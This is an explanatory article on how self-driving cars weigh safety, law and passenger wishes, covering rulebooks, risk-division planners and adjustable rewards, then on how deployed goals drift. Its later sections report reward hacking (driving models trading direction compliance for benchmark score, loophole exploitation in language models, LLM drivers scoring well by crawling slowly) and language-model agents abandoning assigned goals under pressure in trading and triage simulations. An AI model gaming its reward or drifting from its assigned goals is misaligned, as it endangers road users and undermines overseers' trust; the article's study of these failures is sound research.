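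The weights act as exchange rates. When w_d is 4, a minute of delay counts as much as a four-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Over a million such encounters, this setting would allow four serious injuries to save passengers a minute each, or nearly two years altogether. Societies make trades of this kind whenever they set a speed limit above walking pace, though they sound monstrous when stated this way. A stronger objection is that an engineer can make the trade without noticing. Someone who raises w_d because test riders found the car timid also gives the cyclist's safety less weight relative to time.

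### Hard constraints

To prevent this, an engineer can take the cyclist's gap and the solid line out of the sum and turn them into limits:

minimise J(u) subject to gap(u) ≥ 1.5 m and l(u) = 0

where u is a candidate path. Squeezing past fails the gap limit and crossing fails the line limit, so the car waits, even if someone multiplies the weight on delay by a hundred.

Limits cause difficulty when no path satisfies them. Suppose the car is passing legally on another road and the cyclist wobbles to within 1.2 metres of it. Every possible path now breaks the gap limit for at least an instant, so the planner has no permitted path to choose. The limit also treats a gap of 1.4 metres and a gap of 10 centimetres as the same failure, just when the difference matters most. Engineers commonly let the planner exceed a limit in exchange for a very large penalty, but this makes the limit a weighted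 penalty again, with a large weight.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a structure that the driverless-car company nuTonomy was using in its vehicles. The structure treats no outcome as infeasible, so the car must take the least bad one even if all of them are terrible.

In a rulebook, a rule r gives each outcome x a number, r(x), for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its greatest excess, so that a car that has to speed does it briefly and by as little as possible. The rules have a priority order. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

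for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose the order for the cyclist case is injury risk, then the gap, then the line, then delay. Waiting has the lowest injury risk, so the car waits, whatever the lower rules favor. It would wait even if the delay were three hours, because delay is ranked last and has no weight that anyone could raise. Only different predictions or a different order would change the car's choice.

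Censi and colleagues also allow rules to stay unranked relative to each other. This differs from giving rules equal rank, which lets an engineer merge them into one weighted sum. In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks the lane. The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle unranked between them. Any way round is then better than staying put, but the rulebook does not specify whether the car should squeeze past inside the lane or cross the line to leave more room. Whoever completes the rulebook makes that choice. When the researchers ranked clearance above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle, and when they reversed the order, it stayed in its lane and passed closer.

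A rulebook can be written in stages. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a ranking, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already contained. A common rulebook could therefore cover what every country agrees on, with local detail added later. nuTonomy's own rulebook had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals.

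An order of priorities can also be a bad one. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared in the planner's model of the road, about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the planner treated all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority over avoiding others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. This avoided blame but made the impact faster, which may be worse for the people in the two vehicles.

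### When a tiny risk outranks any delay

A strict priority order stops the car from endangering the cyclist to save the passenger time, but it also lets a tiny difference in risk override the passenger's wishes. Suppose the centre line is dashed, so overtaking is legal, and the opposite lane is empty for a kilometre. The software estimates an injury risk of 1.00 per million for waiting and 1.01 for overtaking. The difference of one in a hundred million is probably much smaller than the error in either estimate, yet it keeps the car behind the bicycle for the rest of the road.

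The obvious fix, ignoring small differences, can make the software's rankings circular. Suppose the software ignores any difference in risk below 1 per million and then chooses the shorter delay. Three paths have risks of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 per million and delays of three, two and one minutes. The two-minute path beats the three-minute path, and the one-minute path beats the two-minute path, because each is quicker and the risks are close. But the three-minute path beats the one-minute path because its risk is lower by 1.6 per million, so every path loses to another.

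Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids the circle by measuring each path against a fixed threshold instead of against the other paths. The violation of a rule becomes

e(x) = max{ρ(x) − γ, 0}

where ρ(x) is the risk of breaking the rule and γ is the largest acceptable risk. Everything at or below γ counts as equally good. The paper proves that comparisons made this way never run in a circle. It also shows that a weighted cost and a strict priority order are special cases, the first with all rules at equal rank and the second with every rule ranked above or below every other.

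With γ set at 3.5 per million for injury, the original table gives an excess of 0 for waiting, 0 for crossing the line and 0.5 for squeezing past, so squeezing past is ruled out. If the line is solid, crossing it would break the line rule, so the car waits. If the line is dashed, both remaining options satisfy the rule, so the car takes the one with less delay and overtakes with plenty of room. This is roughly what a good driver does, and it requires no weight on delay.

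The measure ρ can differ from rule to rule, and the choice matters because the cyclist's behavior is uncertain. If five of 100 equally likely futures end with a harm of 10 and the rest with none, the average harm is 0.5 and the worst case is 10. A third measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, and for the worst tenth of these futures it is 5. A planner that uses the average may pass the cyclist when one that uses conditional value at risk would not.

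In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), Wongpiromsarn turns the idea into a planning method. Starting with the most important rule, the software keeps every driving policy that meets the threshold, or the least bad ones if none does, then applies the next rule to those that remain. If it runs out of computing time, it returns the best policy found so far, with a guaranteed bound on how far it is from the best possible policy. Wongpiromsarn tried the method on simulated motorway merging, with rules on collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort.

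A threshold also makes the car ignore differences in risk below it. In the example, the threshold is 3.5 per million, so on the dashed-line road the car would triple the risk of injury from 1 to 3 per million to save its passenger one second. An engineer can reduce this problem by adding a lowest-priority rule that weighs the remaining risk against delay. This brings back an exchange rate between the two, but only among paths that are already acceptable.

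### Priorities that depend on the situation

One fixed order will not suit every vehicle on every road. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, built a public benchmark around this problem, with 19 driving rules and a set of simulated scenes to test them in. The rules could have more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, so the researchers sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Their default order is:

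1. safety-critical rules, which directly affect people's safety
2. road compliance, which means keeping to the structure of the road
3. safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother
4. social interpretability, which makes the car predictable to others
5. precautionary measures against dangers that may develop

By default, passenger comfort and progress towards the destination have the lowest priority, but users can rearrange the order. For an ambulance on duty, progress can move above road compliance, so it may briefly drive against the flow of traffic. At a busy junction, where hesitation confuses people, social interpretability should move up. A car with weakened brakes needs more distance, so precautionary and safety-enhancing rules matter more.

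Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, a manoeuvre the default order would have ruled out. The order is a good fit for their other example, in which a Waymo car in Austin swerved and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic when a scooter rider fell in front of it.

To score a drive, the benchmark gives each broken rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it. When the rules are in a strict order, breaking one outweighs breaking all the lower ones together. With four rules, for example, the top rule has a weight of 8, while the other three have weights of 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7. The score does not depend on how badly the car broke each rule.

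Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving programs, one that follows a planned path and one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The tests used 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports, and software searched each scene for the settings most likely to cause trouble. Depending on the program and the type of scene, at least one rule was broken in 77% to 99% of runs. These rates do not predict failures in ordinary traffic, because the tests were designed to provoke failures and neither program resembles a commercial system. The priority scores are more informative than a count of runs with violations, which would have missed most of the difference between the programs in near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists. Both programs broke some rule in more than 96% of those runs, but the path-following program's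 average score was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the trained one.

### Preferences learned from human choices

Instead of choosing weights or an order, engineers can infer them from what people prefer. A standard method shows people pairs of drives and assumes that the chance of preferring drive A to drive B depends on the difference in their costs:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(J(A) − J(B)))

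Suppose two clips differ only by a minute of delay, and 73% of viewers prefer the quicker one. The formula then gives each minute of delay a penalty of about 1.0. If two other clips differ only by half a metre of gap, and 95% prefer the wider pass, losing that half metre gets a penalty of about 2.9. With these invented figures, waiting three minutes in the original case has a penalty of 3.0 and squeezing past has a penalty of 2.9, so the model predicts an almost even split, although nobody compared those two options directly.

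A cost function learned this way is still a weighted sum, so a long enough delay will outweigh the gap left for the cyclist. The weights also depend on who watched the clips. Cyclists would presumably give more weight to half a metre of clearance than commuters would, and averaging the two groups would hide the disagreement. More flexible models can capture preferences that a weighted sum cannot, but they are harder to inspect.

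Chang and colleagues compared their rulebook with learned models on Reasonable Crowd, an existing dataset in which people chose between pairs of possible paths in 92 traffic scenes. The rulebook's default order, which they had not fitted to these choices, agreed with the majority 80.9% of the time. A random forest, which combines many learned decision trees, reached 82.3%, and logistic regression, a simpler learned model, reached 79.1%. A typical annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

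Fitting a separate order to each scene raised agreement to about 86%. The researchers seem to have scored these orders on the same choices they used to fit them, so some of the gain may not be real. The order changed, for example, in a scene where several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default order favoured a sharp lane change to restore the gap, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had chosen to approach it.

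The results also depended on how a rule measured a violation. When the researchers used the car's centre point instead of its whole body to judge whether it was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook ranked 69 pairs differently and agreement fell by two percentage points.

Chang and colleagues left out progress and comfort because the dataset could not be used to test either. The 80.9% figure therefore gives no evidence about how much delay people would accept to give a cyclist more room, which is the most important trade-off when driving behind one.

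### Dividing risk among road users

So far the injury risk has been a single number for everyone combined. Squeezing past and crossing the line have similar totals, 4 and 3 per million, but they put different people at risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that takes this difference into account.

For each path and each person, the planner calculates risk as the probability of a collision times the expected harm, R = p·H, and keeps the highest value along the path. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the sudden change of speed that the crash would inflict. For road user A hit by road user B, the change is

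Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,600 kg car at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is doing 5, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the link from Δv to serious injury on US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. They deliberately left out age, sex and other personal traits.

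The planner then combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk per person. J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of people. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. J_R gives less weight, though never zero, to the risk of people who are responsible for it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The table splits the invented totals among three people and calculates J_B and J_E.

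| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squeeze past | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.60 |
| Cross the line | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Squeezing past is a third worse than crossing when measured by average risk. It is more than six times worse when measured by inequality of risk, because nearly all the danger falls on the cyclist.

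However, the inequality term can make the planner endanger the passenger for nobody's benefit, which philosophers call levelling down. If there is no oncoming driver and J_B and J_E have equal weight, squeezing past scores 2.0 + 3.8 = 5.8. A different path that raises the passenger's risk from 0.1 to 1.1 and does nothing for the cyclist scores 2.5 + 2.8 = 5.3, so the planner would choose it. A smaller weight on inequality prevents this but gives the cyclist less protection.

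The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If any paths stay below this limit, the planner considers only those and adds the costs of comfort and journey time to J_risk. If none do, it drops comfort and time and minimises J_risk alone. This avoids a problem with ordinary hard constraints, which can leave a planner with no permitted path. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car that stays behind cyclists because overtaking would be too risky. They don't propose values for the limit or the weights, which they want society to set.

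The researchers ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, with equal weights and no responsibility term, and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group. Those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner, while those to the car were similar with both. Simulated crashes caused about the same harm to people outside the car with either planner, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes. Other road users in the scenes followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

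Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A cyclist who cannot see a car approaching from behind is unsure what it will do, and the car's estimate leaves out the risk this creates. Their own planner estimates each risk from both points of view. In 683 simulated scenes, minimising the average of the two estimates raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a self-centred planner, and lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the other road users' view produced the highest total risk, because it increased the car's risk so much. The researchers set by hand how uncertain other people were about the car, since models that could estimate this are still at an early stage.

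### Looking for conflicts before deployment

All these methods assume that the engineers already know which values are at stake. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose identifying those values while the vehicle is being designed. They do this by looking for conflicts, meaning situations in which no available option satisfies every relevant goal or value.

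Developers begin with a cautious guess at what the people affected care about. They build a simplified model of an encounter, including everyone's goals, beliefs and possible actions, and use software to search it for situations that end in conflict. They show these situations to the people affected, perhaps as animations, then correct the model and the guess and search again until the results match what those people expect.

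The main worked example is again a car passing a cyclist. The model starts with a car that gives little weight to other people's comfort, so that the search finds legal passes that still frighten the cyclist. Cyclists shown these scenes with different lighting and road surfaces may then mention things that no engineer had listed, such as spray from a wet road. The developers can remove the conflict by changing the car's beliefs (better detection of discomfort), its available actions (no close passes) or its goals (less emphasis on journey time).

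For conflicts that nobody found in advance, Rakow and colleagues define a zone in which the car may settle trade-offs itself, with conditions for entering and leaving it. In their motorway example, the car balances emissions, journey time and smooth traffic, and the driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car becomes 85% confident that it will exceed that 20% limit, it asks the driver what to do. The priorities inside a zone can depend on the trip. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, saving fuel matters less than punctuality on the way to an important meeting but may matter more on a leisure trip.

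The proposal is a design that has not yet been trialled. Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that many steps are not automated and that nobody has defined precisely when a car has failed to uphold a value. The search can find only conflicts that the model can represent. AIhub gives the example of a dog running into the road and assumes that swerving towards an oncoming car or into a barrier risks only material damage. A model built on that assumption would leave out the people who might be hurt in the crash.

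### Weights that a passenger can shift

Some trade-offs are the passenger's own business, and a car could let them change during the ride. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one driving model that a user can adjust without retraining. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model a single reward for each moment of driving. Theirs gives it five:

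r = (r_core, r_aggressiveness, r_comfort, r_speed, r_efficiency)

The core reward covers collisions, lane keeping, the speed limit and progress along the route, and the user cannot change it. The other four rewards have weights between 0 and 1. The model takes the current weights as an input, and during training the researchers varied them at random, so the model learned to drive for any combination.

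The adjustment worked. In a simulated right turn, the car took the corner with a lateral acceleration of 0.9 metres per second squared when set entirely to comfort, and peaked at 4.2 when set entirely to aggressiveness. But the car drove poorly. The best version completed 57% of its routes on average, in a simulation that ignored traffic lights. Surmann and colleagues report collisions only as averages over all settings, so it is unclear whether the aggressive setting crashed more often than the comfortable one.

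Keeping the core reward out of the user's reach is sensible, but it may not be enough. A core reward is still a number that the model can trade against other numbers. With the published coefficients, a full preference for speed earns up to 1.75 points for each tenth of a second at the target speed, while straying out of the lane costs 2. A model that adds these up could find a brief incursion worthwhile. (Models also find ways to earn reward that their designers never intended, which is a separate problem.)

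The cyclist example has the same weakness. Raising the weight on delay from 2 to 4 made the car squeeze past the cyclist, even though the weights on injury and the gap stayed the same. The weight on delay seems to be the passenger's to set, since it is their time. But only the ratios between weights matter in a weighted cost, so a passenger who controls one weight also controls the relative influence of the others. In *Drive My Way*, the passenger's remark could also change the safety threshold itself.

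Locking particular weights therefore protects nobody unless a limit or rule ranked above the weighted sum restricts what it can choose. The acceptable risk to other people, the gap to a cyclist, the traffic rules and the order among them should be limits or higher rules that the passenger cannot change. The passenger can then control comfort, energy use, route and the delay weight, and can set the delay weight as high as it goes. With an impatient rider, the car overtakes promptly and with a wide gap on the dashed-line road, but waits on the solid-line road. Some riders will always leave the slider at "fast", so the engineers should set the thresholds on the assumption that every rider will use all the risk those thresholds allow.

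The car should normally grant a passenger's request for more room when overtaking, which could raise the minimum gap from one and a half metres to two. The minimum still needs a cap, because a car required to leave five metres would never be able to overtake.

### Reading the values, moving them and meeting the unexpected

| Method | Can an outsider read the values? | Can a passenger move them? | What happens in unforeseen cases? |
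|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost | Yes, if the maker publishes weights and units | Easily, and one weight affects all the others | It always picks something, perhaps absurd |
| Hard constraints | Yes, as a list of limits | Only if the maker allows it | It may find no permitted path |
| Rulebook with thresholds | Mostly, from the order and the thresholds | Safely, within the lowest rules | It picks the least serious violation of the rules it has |
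| Explicit division of risk | Partly, since the harm model matters as much as the weights | Yes, but the weights concern other people's safety | It minimises estimated risk, if the estimate is sound |
| Learned preferences | Hardly, unless the model is simple | Only if training included adjustable weights | It extrapolates from the examples |

Publishing the numbers does not by itself make a car's behaviour clear. Surmann and colleagues list 29 coefficients, including a base penalty of 5 for a collision and a bonus of 20 for reaching the destination. A collision also ends the drive and forfeits the bonus, so the penalty alone doesn't show how strongly the car is discouraged from crashing. A rulebook is easier to follow, because anyone who asks why the car chose a path can look for the highest-ranked rule on which that path beat the alternative. But a rule may not require what its name suggests.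 *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) publishes a catalogue of 25 rules with their thresholds. The rules for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no drive can violate, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded human path, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement. The catalogue labels them openly, but someone who saw only the names would overestimate what was required of the car.

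All the methods struggle most with unforeseen cases when no term represents what matters. If no rule or weight covers spray, a car that soaks a cyclist by driving through a deep puddle gets a perfect score as long as it passes at the correct distance. A learned model might do better if enough of its examples included wet cyclists, but nobody could confirm that by inspecting the model. The handover that Rakow and colleagues propose would help only if the car recognised the problem, and a driverless taxi would also need a remote employee free to answer before it reached the puddle.

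## How a deployed vehicle's goals drift from its rules

A car's makers choose its thresholds and priorities once, but the car may then drive for years while updates, new training data and its passengers change it. Suppose a car that used to wait behind a slow cyclist now crosses the solid line to pass. The cause could be a perception error, where the cameras missed the worn paint but the car still avoids every line it detects. The reward could have been badly specified and never penalised crossing, in which case the car would have crossed on its first day under the same conditions. Or the operator may have decided that its cars should cross when the road is clear, which is a change of policy, whether or not it is legal.

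Goal drift is a change in what a car pursues that makes its behavior depart from the intended rules, when nobody with authority over those rules decided on the change. A bad reward can cause drift if engineers apply it later to a car that used to respect the line, and the car starts crossing the line as a side effect that no one chose.

Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's more assertive driving, the two best-known changes on public roads, are not drift by this standard, because the companies chose them. Some of the violations people saw after Waymo's change might be drift. Clearer examples come from research, in which some driving models kept to the correct direction of travel less well after reward training, and some language-model agents gradually abandoned an assigned goal.

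### Copying drivers who break rules

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, express the imitation of recorded human driving as minimising

(1/N) · Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is what the sensors recorded in clip i, yᵢ is what the human driver did, π(oᵢ) is what the model would do, and L measures the gap between the two. Traffic law does not appear in the sum.

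How a model handles bad habits in its training data depends on its training loss. Suppose that 70 of 100 drivers stop at a stop sign and 30 roll through at 8 km/h. If the loss is the squared difference in speed, the model learns the average, 2.4 km/h, so it rolls through every time at a speed no driver chose. Models built on a language model usually learn a probability for each of several discrete actions instead. If such a model always takes the most likely action, it always stops.

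A car that rolls through stop signs from its first day has a specification fault, but drift can begin later, when the mix of driving recordings used to train it changes. Suppose the company expands into a city where 60% of drivers roll through stop signs, and retrains the car's model on recordings from there. A model that always takes the most likely action will now never stop at those signs, even though nobody has changed a rule and the new city's drivers are only somewhat worse than the old city's.

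Human corrections can also cause a vehicle's goals to drift from its rules. Yang and colleagues describe methods that learn from takeovers by treating an expert's actions after taking the wheel as better than what the model was about to do. That makes sense when the human prevented a crash, but in the Ulm experiments people intervened mostly to speed or to stop where stopping was illegal. If a manufacturer collected takeovers from ordinary owners without sorting them, the model would learn to speed and stop illegally.

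Engineers can filter the data. One method in the survey, DriveDPO, ranks paths by both their similarity to human driving and a rule-based safety score, so a path that looks human but is unsafe ranks lower, though only if the score measures what makes it unsafe.

### Rewards that stand in for good driving

Post-training, the stage after imitation, often uses such scores as rewards. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lists a fairly typical set of reward terms, several of which vary randomly in size during training.

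| What the term covers | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 within 2 metres of it |
| Collision | a base penalty of 0 to 3, plus 0.1 times the speed |
| Leaving the road | a penalty of 0 to 3 |
| Speeding | −0.1 whenever the car is over the limit |
| Time to collision | −0.1 whenever it falls below a threshold |
| Comfort | up to −0.033 for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the car exceeds |

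Each term stands in for something harder to measure. The speeding penalty, for instance, is the same whether the car exceeds the limit by 1 km/h or by 40. Slowing down therefore doesn't reduce the penalty unless the car slows all the way to the limit.

Developers can't simply leave out rewards for making progress. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a model trained only on safety rewards avoided collisions well but made little progress, and scored 72.0 on a standard benchmark. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4, but such a reward also gives the car less credit whenever it obeys a rule that makes it wait.

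*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about language models, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. It cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a variant with reward training did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this comparison as suggestive.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for the same problem in driving. They studied the score of NAVSIM, a benchmark that many developers also use as a training reward:

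score = C · R · (5P + 5T + 2F) / 12

C falls below 1 if the car causes a collision, and R falls below 1 if it leaves the road, so either failure can reduce the whole score to zero. P is progress, T is time to collision and F is comfort. The original version records whether the car drives in the correct direction but gives this a weight of zero.

To see what that omission allows, the researchers built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on everything the score counts. In each pair, one path followed the correct lane and the other ran against traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

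In a comparison of published models before and after reward training, the smaller version of the ReCogDrive model improved its score from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with the direction of travel fell from 0.980 to 0.967. The drop is small, but the shortfall from perfect compliance grew by about two-thirds. The larger version showed a similar pattern. The developers presumably did not want more driving on the wrong side, so this fits the definition of drift, although these were research models and not cars in service.

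Reward training does not always have this effect. Another model, NoRD, improved both its score and its direction compliance, perhaps because it started from a much lower level. A newer version of the benchmark includes direction compliance in its score, but both ReCogDrive models still scored higher after training because gains elsewhere outweighed the loss. Someone checking only the total score would therefore have approved the update under either version.

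Some developers now use a stricter reward in training than in the final test. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that scores a path only at three and five seconds, so a model could stray between those times without lowering its score. The test also gives full credit for matching whichever human-rated path is easiest to match. The training reward instead scores the path at every second from one to five and blends the rated paths in fixed proportions. *DriveReward* (2026) reports that adding scores for legality and for following commands improved safety across several models but slightly reduced efficiency.

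### Drivers that found it safest to go slowly

A score can also reward doing very little. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small language models drive on a simulated motorway. They told the models to put safety first but to drive at about 30 metres per second whenever that was safe. At each step, the model chose to change lane, speed up, slow down or "idle", which meant keeping its lane and speed.

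The models mostly slowed down or idled. In one setting, Gemma3-12B finished 94% of its drives without a collision, compared with 79% for a conventional driver trained by trial and error. But Gemma3-12B never changed lane and averaged only about 20.5 metres per second, close to the slowest speed on the scale, while the conventional driver averaged 26.4. In this simulator, faster traffic soon pulls ahead of a slow car and leaves the road around it empty, so driving slowly looked like skilful driving. On a real motorway, the traffic behind would have to brake or swerve.

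Anvar and colleagues prompted these models and did not train them on the collision count. Nothing changed over time, so this is exploitation of a flawed test and not drift. Their next experiment comes closer to drift, because they trained conventional drivers while a language model graded each action from 0 to 10. When they added the grades of a model called Qwen3-14B to the ordinary reward, the trained driver had fewer collisions but slowed to 22.6 metres per second. When they averaged the two signals instead, its average speed was 27.3 metres per second and it finished only 57% of its drives without a collision. The grader, its instructions and the road were the same, and only the formula for combining the rewards differed. Small models from 2025 are a poor guide to how a current one would grade, but an engineer could change that formula without thinking of it as a decision about how much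 risk to accept.

### Rewards and the loss of other abilities

Post-training may also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,285 questions to test whether driving models understand whether and how things in a scene affect the car. A green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter if they stepped out, and a parked van may not matter at all.

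Researchers compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Three of the driving models had gone through reward training, each with a different design.

| Driving model | What the reward covered | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | the quality of the explanation, its match with the car's motion, and the path | −33.7 points |
| ReCogDrive | the NAVSIM score, applied only to the part that plans the path | −8.7 points |
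| OpenREAD | correct answers to driving questions, and the path | −2.3 points |

Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's reward for matching explanations to motion discouraged reasoning that doesn't lead to typical driving. OpenREAD's reward gave credit for a right answer regardless of the path the car took. ReCogDrive's language component stayed frozen during reward training, so its loss must have occurred at an earlier stage.

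The researchers acknowledge that three models are too few to establish the cause, and they did not retrain any model with a different reward. The comparison also does not always use the exact base model. ReCogDrive was built on InternVL3 but is compared with InternVL-3.5. Answering questions is also a different skill from driving. Across all 13 models in the study, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path accuracy, and Alpamayo 1.5 was among the better planners. The comparison is therefore a reason to test rewards for side effects, but it is weak evidence that any particular reward makes a car break rules.

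### A passenger who likes to speed

Personalisation can produce drift without anybody retraining the model. Suppose a car adjusts its speed to please one passenger, who is happiest at 12 km/h over the limit. The car starts at the limit, and after each trip it moves a tenth of the way from its current speed towards the one the passenger prefers. If sₙ is the number of km/h over the limit after n trips, then

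sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + 0.1 · (12 − sₙ), which gives sₙ = 12 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After one trip the car drives 1.2 km/h over the limit, and after ten trips it drives 7.8 km/h over. In a 50 km/h zone, its braking distance is then about a third longer than at the limit. The passenger may never notice the change, because no single step exceeds 1.2 km/h, and may never have asked for it, unlike a driver who selects a fast speed profile.

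The offset rises because only the passenger gives feedback, and people walking along the road cannot rate the trip. If they could, and the car also moved a tenth of the way towards the limit on their behalf after each trip, the offset would settle at 6 km/h, halfway between the two wishes. The car would still be speeding, because more balanced feedback produces a compromise between those wishes rather than compliance with the law.

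A cap works differently, because it does not depend on anyone's feedback.

| Trips | Passenger's feedback only | Equal feedback in favour of the limit | Passenger's feedback with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

With the cap, the car reaches 3 km/h over the limit on the third trip and stays there, whether the passenger would like 12 over or 40. The manufacturer has in effect chosen the final speed for every impatient customer. A cap of zero would keep all their cars within the speed limit and still let a nervous passenger teach the car to go slower.

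The cap limits the car's speed but does not stop the software from learning. If the software keeps updating its estimate of what the passenger wants and applies the cap only when driving, the estimate reaches 10.5 km/h after twenty trips. A software update that raised the cap from 3 to 10 km/h would then immediately make this car 7 km/h faster. Once the cap prevents further increases in speed, the car might also learn to follow more closely or brake later, if those settings have no limits of their own.

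The model assumes that the passenger's preferred speed stays fixed, which may understate the drift. If a passenger gets used to each new speed and always wants to go 5 km/h faster than the current one, the car's speed would rise by half a kilometre per hour on every trip, with no end point. If the manufacturer trained its next default driver on recordings from such cars, the faster driving would spread to people who had never expressed a preference.

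### Language-model agents under pressure

If a vehicle takes instructions in words, its goals could also drift from its rules during a long conversation, even though its weights stay the same. The best experiments on this involve trading stocks and sorting patients, and neither of the two main studies tested a vehicle.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent started with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. In one experiment, news articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed the agent towards the other goal over 30 rounds of trading, but never ordered it to switch.

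The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent puts into the right stocks without this pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the instructions merely stated it, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Instructions that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

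Firm instructions helped less when the agent had to switch goals. In another experiment, the agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, and drifted only slightly. Agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new wrong ones.

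Arike and colleagues tested why the agents' goals drift. Filling the conversation with a single repeated token caused little drift, so length alone was probably not responsible. Filling it with many examples of the agent giving nonsense answers caused more. The agents seem to have continued the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

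Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 rounds of pressure, while the others showed at most minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each newer model take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably, but after a 32-round simulation with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten rounds.

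In a second setting, an emergency room, the agent was assigned to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths pushed it towards treating the sickest. Models recovered better there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Most people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case. A drift score measures departure from the assigned goal, which may be a bad one.

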